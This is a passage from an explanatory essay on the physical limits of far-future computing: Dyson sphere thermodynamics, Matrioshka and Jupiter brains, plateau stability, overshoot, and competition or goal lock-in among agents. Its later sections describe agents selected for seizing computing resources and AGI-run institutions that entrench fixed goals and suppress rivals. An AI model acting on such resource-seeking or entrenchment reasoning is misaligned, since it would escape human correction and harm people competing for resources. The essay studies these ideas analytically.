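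A civilisation at a computing equilibrium could therefore keep becoming more capable for a long time. How quickly it improved would depend on the kind of work it did. Trying every possible program would achieve little, because after a million years the search would have reached programs only 20 bits longer than those it reached in the first year. Experiments could achieve more because they bring in new information.

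Finite memory limits this growth. A memory of 10²⁵ bits that received 10¹² bits of new information a second would fill up in about 320,000 years. After that, the machine could still improve by replacing less useful knowledge with more useful knowledge. But for any fixed set of tasks, a finite memory has some best possible contents. Once the machine had found them, it could not get better at those tasks on the same hardware.

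A learner might run out of new rules to discover about the world sooner. Suppose a learner like AIXI lives in an environment whose shortest description is K bits long. It gives the correct description a starting weight of 2^(−K). Over its whole future, it needs at most K more bits to record its observations than it would if it had known the rules from the start. It could go on learning about particular events for ever, but it would have only a finite amount to learn about the rules that govern them. New tasks or rivals could still make further knowledge valuable. The civilisation could store that knowledge by building more memory, but once it was using all accessible matter, more memory would mean fewer processors.

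## What state would follow and whether it would be stable

Suppose that growth passes the nearer ceilings on Ord's list and reaches physical limits, and that machines around the Sun capture all its light. We can calculate how hot such a system would be, how much it could compute and how long signals would take to cross it. These calculations give a range of possible states. How long any of them lasted would depend on its fuel, how growth responded to limits and the machines' goals.

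### A computer around one star

A structure that surrounds a star and captures its light is called a Dyson sphere, after Freeman Dyson, who suggested looking for them in 1960. Imagine one of radius R that uses all the Sun's power, L = 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, to erase bits, and radiates the resulting heat outwards into space. In a steady state, the heat leaving equals the sunlight arriving:

L = 4πR²σT⁴,

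where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is one astronomical unit (AU), the temperature T is 394 K. Landauer's limit then allows L/(kT ln 2), or about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. A signal takes 17 minutes to cross the sphere.

At 100 AU the sphere has 10,000 times the surface, so it can radiate the same power at a tenth of the temperature, about 39 K. Erasing a bit then needs a tenth of the energy, so the limit rises to 10⁴⁸ erasures a second, but signals take 28 hours to cross the sphere. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the radius, so ten times as much computation requires a hundred times the radius, and therefore a hundred times the delay. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) uses the same scaling and puts a 300 K sphere at 1.7 AU and a 30 K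 sphere at 170 AU.

Matter is the other constraint. Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) estimates that the solar system contains 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter, excluding the Sun and all hydrogen and helium. The last column of the table shows how thinly this matter would have to be spread to form a complete sphere.

| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Erasures per second | Time for a signal to cross | Matter per square metre |
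|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 AU | 3,000 K | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 17 seconds | 2,000 tonnes |
| 1 AU | 394 K | 10⁴⁷ | 17 minutes | 600 kilograms |
| 100 AU | 39 K | 10⁴⁸ | 28 hours | 60 grams |
| 10,000 AU | 4 K | 10⁴⁹ | 115 days | 6 milligrams |

(The first row allows for the fact that even an ideal engine at 3,000 K can turn only about half of sunlight into useful work. At 394 K the loss is 7%.)

At 100 AU, the sphere's collectors, computers and radiators would together have to weigh less per square metre than a sheet of printer paper. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) makes a similar point about a sphere at 10,000 AU with the mass of Jupiter, giving its thickness as 4 nanometres. At the density of rock it would be closer to 20 nanometres, which is just as impractical. An even larger sphere would gain little, because space is now at 2.7 K and, without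 refrigeration, no sphere around the Sun could exceed about 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ erasures a second.

In *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the astronomer Jason Wright calculates how a sphere's computing rate depends on its size. A larger sphere is colder, so it extracts slightly more work from starlight and uses less energy for each erasure, but its computing rate grows only as the fourth root of its area. If every square metre needs the same amount of material, ten times the computing takes 10,000 times the matter. Builders would therefore choose a small, hot sphere if they were short of matter and a large, cold one if they were short of energy.

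Signal delay limits how well the parts of a large computer can work together. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, compares the delay across a system with the time each part takes per step. Signals take up to about 100 milliseconds to cross a human brain, whose neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the longest delay is about ten steps. To be as closely coordinated, a sphere with a radius of 1 AU would need steps of about 100 seconds, and one with a radius of 100 AU would need steps of nearly three hours.

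Whether this matters depends on what is being computed. A civilisation that wanted to run a trillion separate simulations could accept long delays, because the simulations wouldn't need to exchange messages. But if it wanted a single mind that could make decisions quickly, it would have to give up most of the possible computation. *Slysh haloes* (2026) describes the operating temperature as a choice between speed and efficiency, and calculates that a joule is enough for thirty times as many erasures at 10 K as at room temperature. Physical law determines the trade-off between the two, but the best temperature depends on the builders' goals.

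### Published designs

The best-known design is the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bradbury (1999) describes it in *Matrioshka Brains*, a manuscript that he warns has not been peer reviewed. The brain would consist of several Dyson spheres, one inside another. The innermost would run on sunlight and radiate its waste heat outwards, the next would run on that heat, and so on until the outermost was almost as cold as space. Each layer would use materials suited to its temperature and orbit as close to the Sun as those materials could survive, to keep signal delays short.

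The design sounds thrifty, since it uses the same energy several times. But a simple calculation shows that nesting adds nothing to the total number of erasures. An ideal engine that receives power L at temperature T₁ and gives off its heat at T₂ can do work at a rate of L(1 − T₂/T₁). If it spends that work on erasing bits at T₂, the number of erasures per second is

(L/k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

If two layers run on sunlight at temperature T_S, the inner one contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T_S and the outer one 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. T₁ cancels in the sum, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T_S, which the outer layer could achieve alone. With layers at 394 K and 39 K, the inner one would do just over 9% of the erasing.

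Wright reaches much the same conclusion with a fuller treatment of radiation in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023). He finds that nesting spheres has little or no advantage for computation, and that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. An inner layer could still be useful for work that needs quick replies.

The computer engineer Wei Dai had proposed an alternative to Bradbury's design, a single supercooled sphere. It would compute reversibly, never erasing a bit at its core, and send unwanted bits to be erased at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. Bradbury replied in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), a message to an online mailing list. He liked the idea of using black holes but objected that cooling the sphere below the temperature of space would take too much energy. He also thought a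 compact machine would spend all its power pumping coolant, and quoted an estimate that one proposed kind of mechanical computer would produce 10¹² watts per cubic metre. The coolant objection is strong against a fast machine, but a slow one with few errors would produce far less heat.

Sandberg's paper describes a machine of roughly this kind called Zeus, a "Jupiter brain", or planet-sized computer. It is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, because the connections between them fill nearly all the rest. At 4 K it can radiate just 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations, which allows 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. A signal crosses it in 0.06 seconds.

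Sandberg compares Zeus with Uranos, a swarm of separate machines at 1 AU that turns 30% of the Sun's power into useful work. He estimates that Uranos performs 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures a second, but this uses only a quarter of the power he assumes it has. The corrected figure is about 3 × 10⁴⁶, a hundred trillion times as many as Zeus, but messages within the swarm take 11 minutes on average. Sandberg suggests combining the two, with machines like Zeus orbiting outside the swarm as archives. A civilisation could therefore use different points on the scale for different tasks.

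Sandberg's third design, a ball of quark matter 100 kilometres in radius, seems impossible. It contains 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, and a mass that large becomes a black hole if it fits within a radius of 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg supposes that rapid rotation keeps the ball from collapsing. But even if its surface moved at the speed of light, it would have only about a ten-thousandth of the spin needed to prevent a horizon from forming.

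### How long the fuel would last

All the states in the table are steady states, but they last only as long as the star does. The Sun will keep shining roughly as it does now for about five billion years. In that time, a sphere at 1 AU could erase about 1.6 × 10⁶⁴ bits, and one at 100 AU could erase ten times as many.

Even during this period the state would change slightly. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years, which would warm a sphere at 1 AU from 394 K to 403 K in the first billion. Later, as a red giant, the Sun will be more than 2,000 times as bright as today and may swell to about the size of the Earth's orbit. Even if the Sun did not reach the sphere, it would heat it to more than 2,600 K. The sphere's owners would have to move it outwards or change the star.

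They would have a good reason to change the star in any case, because stars use their fuel inefficiently. Five billion years of sunlight carries away only about 1/3,000 of the energy in the Sun's mass. Removing the hydrogen and fusing all of it in reactors could yield perhaps 15 times as much. Ćirković and Radujkov suggest that, optimistically, a civilisation might extract more than half of all the energy in matter, though they don't describe a machine that could do so.

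Matter can release around a tenth of its energy as it spirals into a black hole. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) considers computers orbiting the enormous black holes at the centres of galaxies, and notes that careful steering could send a star into the hole. It also mentions that any long-lived structure of this kind would need to repair its eroded surfaces. Repairs take energy and material, so some of the supply must go to maintenance. Better fuel could make a finite stock last thousands of times longer, but it would still run out.

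### What expansion adds

A civilisation could obtain more fuel by spreading to other stars. If it spreads at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows only as the cube of the time t, so its proportional growth rate is 3/t and each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth slows further within a galaxy like ours, because the stars lie mostly in a disc a few thousand light-years thick. Once the frontier has reached both faces of the disc, the volume grows only as the square of the time.

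This produces a local plateau. Suppose that machines take 1,000 years to make full use of a new star system. After 100,000 years of expansion at a constant speed, about 97% of the systems they occupy would have reached their maximum, and all the remaining growth would be at the frontier. Computing power would be constant almost everywhere in this civilisation, though the total would still be rising by about 3% every thousand years.

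The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, because distant ones recede too fast for its probes to catch up. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that self-copying probes from the Earth could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 760 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. They also estimated that a Dyson sphere could collect in about six hours enough energy to launch the whole project. If that is roughly right, a civilisation that had filled one solar system would have little physical reason to stop there.

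The same cosmic expansion will eventually carry most of those galaxies out of contact with one another, leaving many separate civilisations with their own fixed supplies rather than a single computer. If they ever reached a computing equilibrium, each would reach it separately. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) estimates that a civilisation confined within one cosmic horizon could perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations over its whole future.

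### When a plateau is stable

A steady state can be unstable. For example, if a rigid Dyson sphere is a uniform shell, the star's gravitational pulls on its parts cancel out wherever the star is inside it. A shell that starts in the right place can therefore stay there, but nothing brings it back after a slight push, and it drifts until it hits the star. This is one reason the Dyson Minds workshop concludes that Dyson spheres have to be swarms, in which every part follows its own orbit.

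The same distinction applies to growth. Suppose capability follows dA/dt = f(A). A plateau, or fixed point, is a level A* at which f(A*) = 0, so that A no longer changes. Now let something move A away from this level by a small amount u. To a good approximation, u changes at the rate

du/dt = f′(A*) × u,

where f′(A*) is the slope of f at the plateau. If the slope is negative, the gap shrinks exponentially and the plateau is stable. If it is positive, the gap grows. The logistic equation has two fixed points, one at A = 0 with slope k and one at A = K with slope −k. That is why a population that starts near zero leaves it, and one that reaches K stays there.

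When growth happens in rounds, with next A = g(A), a gap of u from the plateau A* becomes g′(A*) × u in the next round. The plateau is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For the logistic rule in rounds, the factor is 1 − k, so growth stops settling once k exceeds 2. A factor just below −1 turns each gap into a slightly larger one on the other side of the plateau.

A system can also be stable under small disturbances but not large ones. Sandberg gives an example in which a computer produces heat only by correcting errors. Cosmic rays and similar causes produce some errors at a rate that doesn't depend on temperature. Heat causes other errors, which increase very steeply as the machine gets hotter. Cooling also increases with temperature, but less steeply.

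In the case Sandberg plots, a machine half as large as the largest that can stay cool would settle at about 350 K. If something heated it to 500 K, it would lose heat faster than it produced it and return to 350 K. But above about 575 K, correcting the extra errors would produce more heat than the surface could radiate. The machine would get hotter and make still more errors until it destroyed itself. The test for small disturbances would not detect this danger, because it considers only the slope at 350 K, which is negative.

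### Delay

In the logistic equation, growth slows as soon as A approaches K. Real builders would be acting on old information, and machines they had already ordered would continue to arrive. We can represent this by making growth depend on the level of A at an earlier time, t − τ:

dA/dt = kA(t) × [1 − A(t − τ)/K].

Ecologists have used this delayed logistic equation since the 1940s for animal populations that respond late to a shortage of food. Close to the plateau, a small gap u follows

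du/dt = −k × u(t − τ).

Trying a solution of the form u = e^(λt) gives λ = −ke^(−λτ). The boundary between stability and instability is where the gap neither shrinks nor grows but oscillates for ever, so that λ = iω. The real part of the equation then requires cos(ωτ) = 0, and the imaginary part requires ω = k sin(ωτ). The smallest delay that satisfies both has ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, and therefore

kτ = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

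With a shorter delay, any oscillations fade and A settles at K, but with a longer one the plateau is unstable, even though K has not changed. When kτ is 2, for instance, A ends up swinging indefinitely between less than a tenth of K and nearly three times K.

Since k is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the threshold is a delay of about 2.3 doubling times. The speed of light is unlikely to cause such a delay within one solar system. Light takes 17 minutes to cross a sphere with a radius of 1 AU, so computing power would have to double about every seven minutes for that delay to matter. Slow construction is a more likely cause. If the number of machines doubled every month, a ten-week delay in responding to a shortage would be enough to reach the threshold.

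The equation also assumes that nobody looks ahead. A single planner who knew how many machines were on order could stop ordering in time, and an intelligent civilisation would presumably know about the danger. The model fits better if many independent builders hide their plans from one another. Each builder may see the shortage coming and still keep building, because the others will take any resources it leaves.

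### Overshoot

A can exceed K in this equation, so K must be the level that a regular supply of energy can sustain, not an absolute physical maximum. How far a civilisation could overshoot that level depends on its reserves.

Suppose that its machines have just reached the number that sunlight can power, and that they continue to double every month by burning a reserve. The reserve holds as much energy as sunlight provides in 1,000 months, or 83 years. If the number of machines relative to the sustainable level is e^(kt), the energy drawn from the reserve by time t is

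(e^(kt) − 1)/k − t,

measured in months of sunlight. This reaches 1,000 after only nine and a half months. By then there are 700 times as many machines as sunlight can power, and when the reserve is gone, more than 99.8% of them have to stop.

This collapse can happen only if the civilisation can use its reserve faster than the reserve refills, and if its growth depends on the energy available now instead of the energy left. Both were true of fishing fleets that grew until the fish were gone. A civilisation that adjusted its growth to its remaining reserve could avoid the collapse. A civilisation might also use up its reserve on purpose to finish an urgent task, then shut down most of its machines as planned. From outside, the planned and unplanned cases could look the same for nine months.

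### Competition for resources

Whether a plateau lasts may depend less on the agents' growth rate than on what they want and whether anyone can stop them from taking one another's computers.

Hutter argues that selection would shape the agents' goals. Agents that aim to acquire computing resources would tend to acquire more of them. They would spread while others died out, until the society consisted mainly of agents that compete for resources. He expects open hostility only where it is advantageous, and compares this to the way economic competition has largely replaced war between countries. He thinks such a world would probably be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants.

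Selection of this kind can be slow at first and then decisive. If one type of agent multiplies 1% faster per generation than all the others, it takes about 2,100 generations to grow from a billionth of the population to half of it. At one generation a month, that is about 170 years, far shorter than the lifetime of a star. On a plateau, the total can't grow, so an agent can gain only if others lose.

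Hutter's argument holds only if agents differ in how hard they pursue resources, their copies inherit the difference, and the effort pays off. If defending a computer takes far fewer resources than seizing one, greedy agents will waste their energy on failed attacks. Agents also may not differ much in how hard they compete, because an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to gather resources now and pursue the goal later. If all the agents reason this way, selection may have little effect on what they ultimately want.

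Hutter says competition might instead give way to worldwide cooperation if someone could quickly and effectively eliminate rule-breakers. He thinks this might require a powerful single government, an end to privacy and severe limits on freedom, as in an ant colony. Such a society would be better described as a single organism, and his argument about selection would no longer apply to it.

### Goals that stay fixed

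Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do this or that it would be good.

Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. A digital institution could avoid both problems. It could store its goals as data, keep many copies and correct any copy that differed from the rest. In an unforeseen situation, it could consult a stored AI system, or a simulation of one of its founders' brains, restored to its original state.

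Keeping many copies and following the majority makes errors very unlikely. Suppose there are 101 copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted between one check and the next. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 copies are corrupted between the same two checks, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷³. With a check every second for ten trillion years, the chance of this ever happening is less than one in 10⁵².

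The weakest part of the argument is the calculation's assumption that the copies fail independently. All 101 copies would share any flaw in the original design, and a shared mistaken belief could make them all misinterpret their goals in the same way. An intruder who found a way to corrupt one copy could probably corrupt the others. Error correction can keep the text of a goal intact, but it can't detect a mistake in the wording the founders chose.

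A lasting institution also needs enough power to deal with rivals. A small institution could preserve its goals perfectly and still lose its computers to a larger one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. It would then have to prevent any competitor from arising within its territory, survive natural disasters and avoid meeting a stronger civilisation from elsewhere.

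### Why physics does not choose between them

Some physical facts bear on the outcome, but they don't all favor the same one. Signal delay makes it harder for one authority to control a large region, which is why *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers a single world government unlikely among very fast minds. Yet a locked-in institution wouldn't have to send orders across the galaxy if every probe carried a full copy of its goals and a way of checking them. Sandberg suggests that a mind could also be built in layers, with fast local parts handling most events and slower parts coordinating them. Similarly, a human spinal reflex pulls a hand back from a hot stove before the brain registers pain.

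Expansion might encourage a race, because whoever reaches a galaxy first may be able to keep it permanently. In the comments on the same essay, one reader argues that physics favours cooperation, because the amount of disorder a civilisation can dispose of grows as the square of its mass. This is true if the civilisation puts its waste into black holes. If two equal civilisations pool their matter, they have four times the capacity of either one alone, so an equal split gives each twice what it had before. But a civilisation that conquered the other would get all of that capacity, so the same physics also increases the reward for conquest.

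A sphere at 1 AU has the same temperature and the same maximum number of bit erasures whether it is occupied by the competitors Hutter describes or by a locked-in institution. Competitors could fill it and fight over it for five billion years, while an institution could run it peacefully or leave most of the sunlight unused. Which of them would occupy it depends on whether attack is easier than defence, whether copies of an institution share hidden flaws, and who controls the first machines before they spread. Once cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies, the outcome could differ from one galaxy to the next, and no galaxy could influence another.
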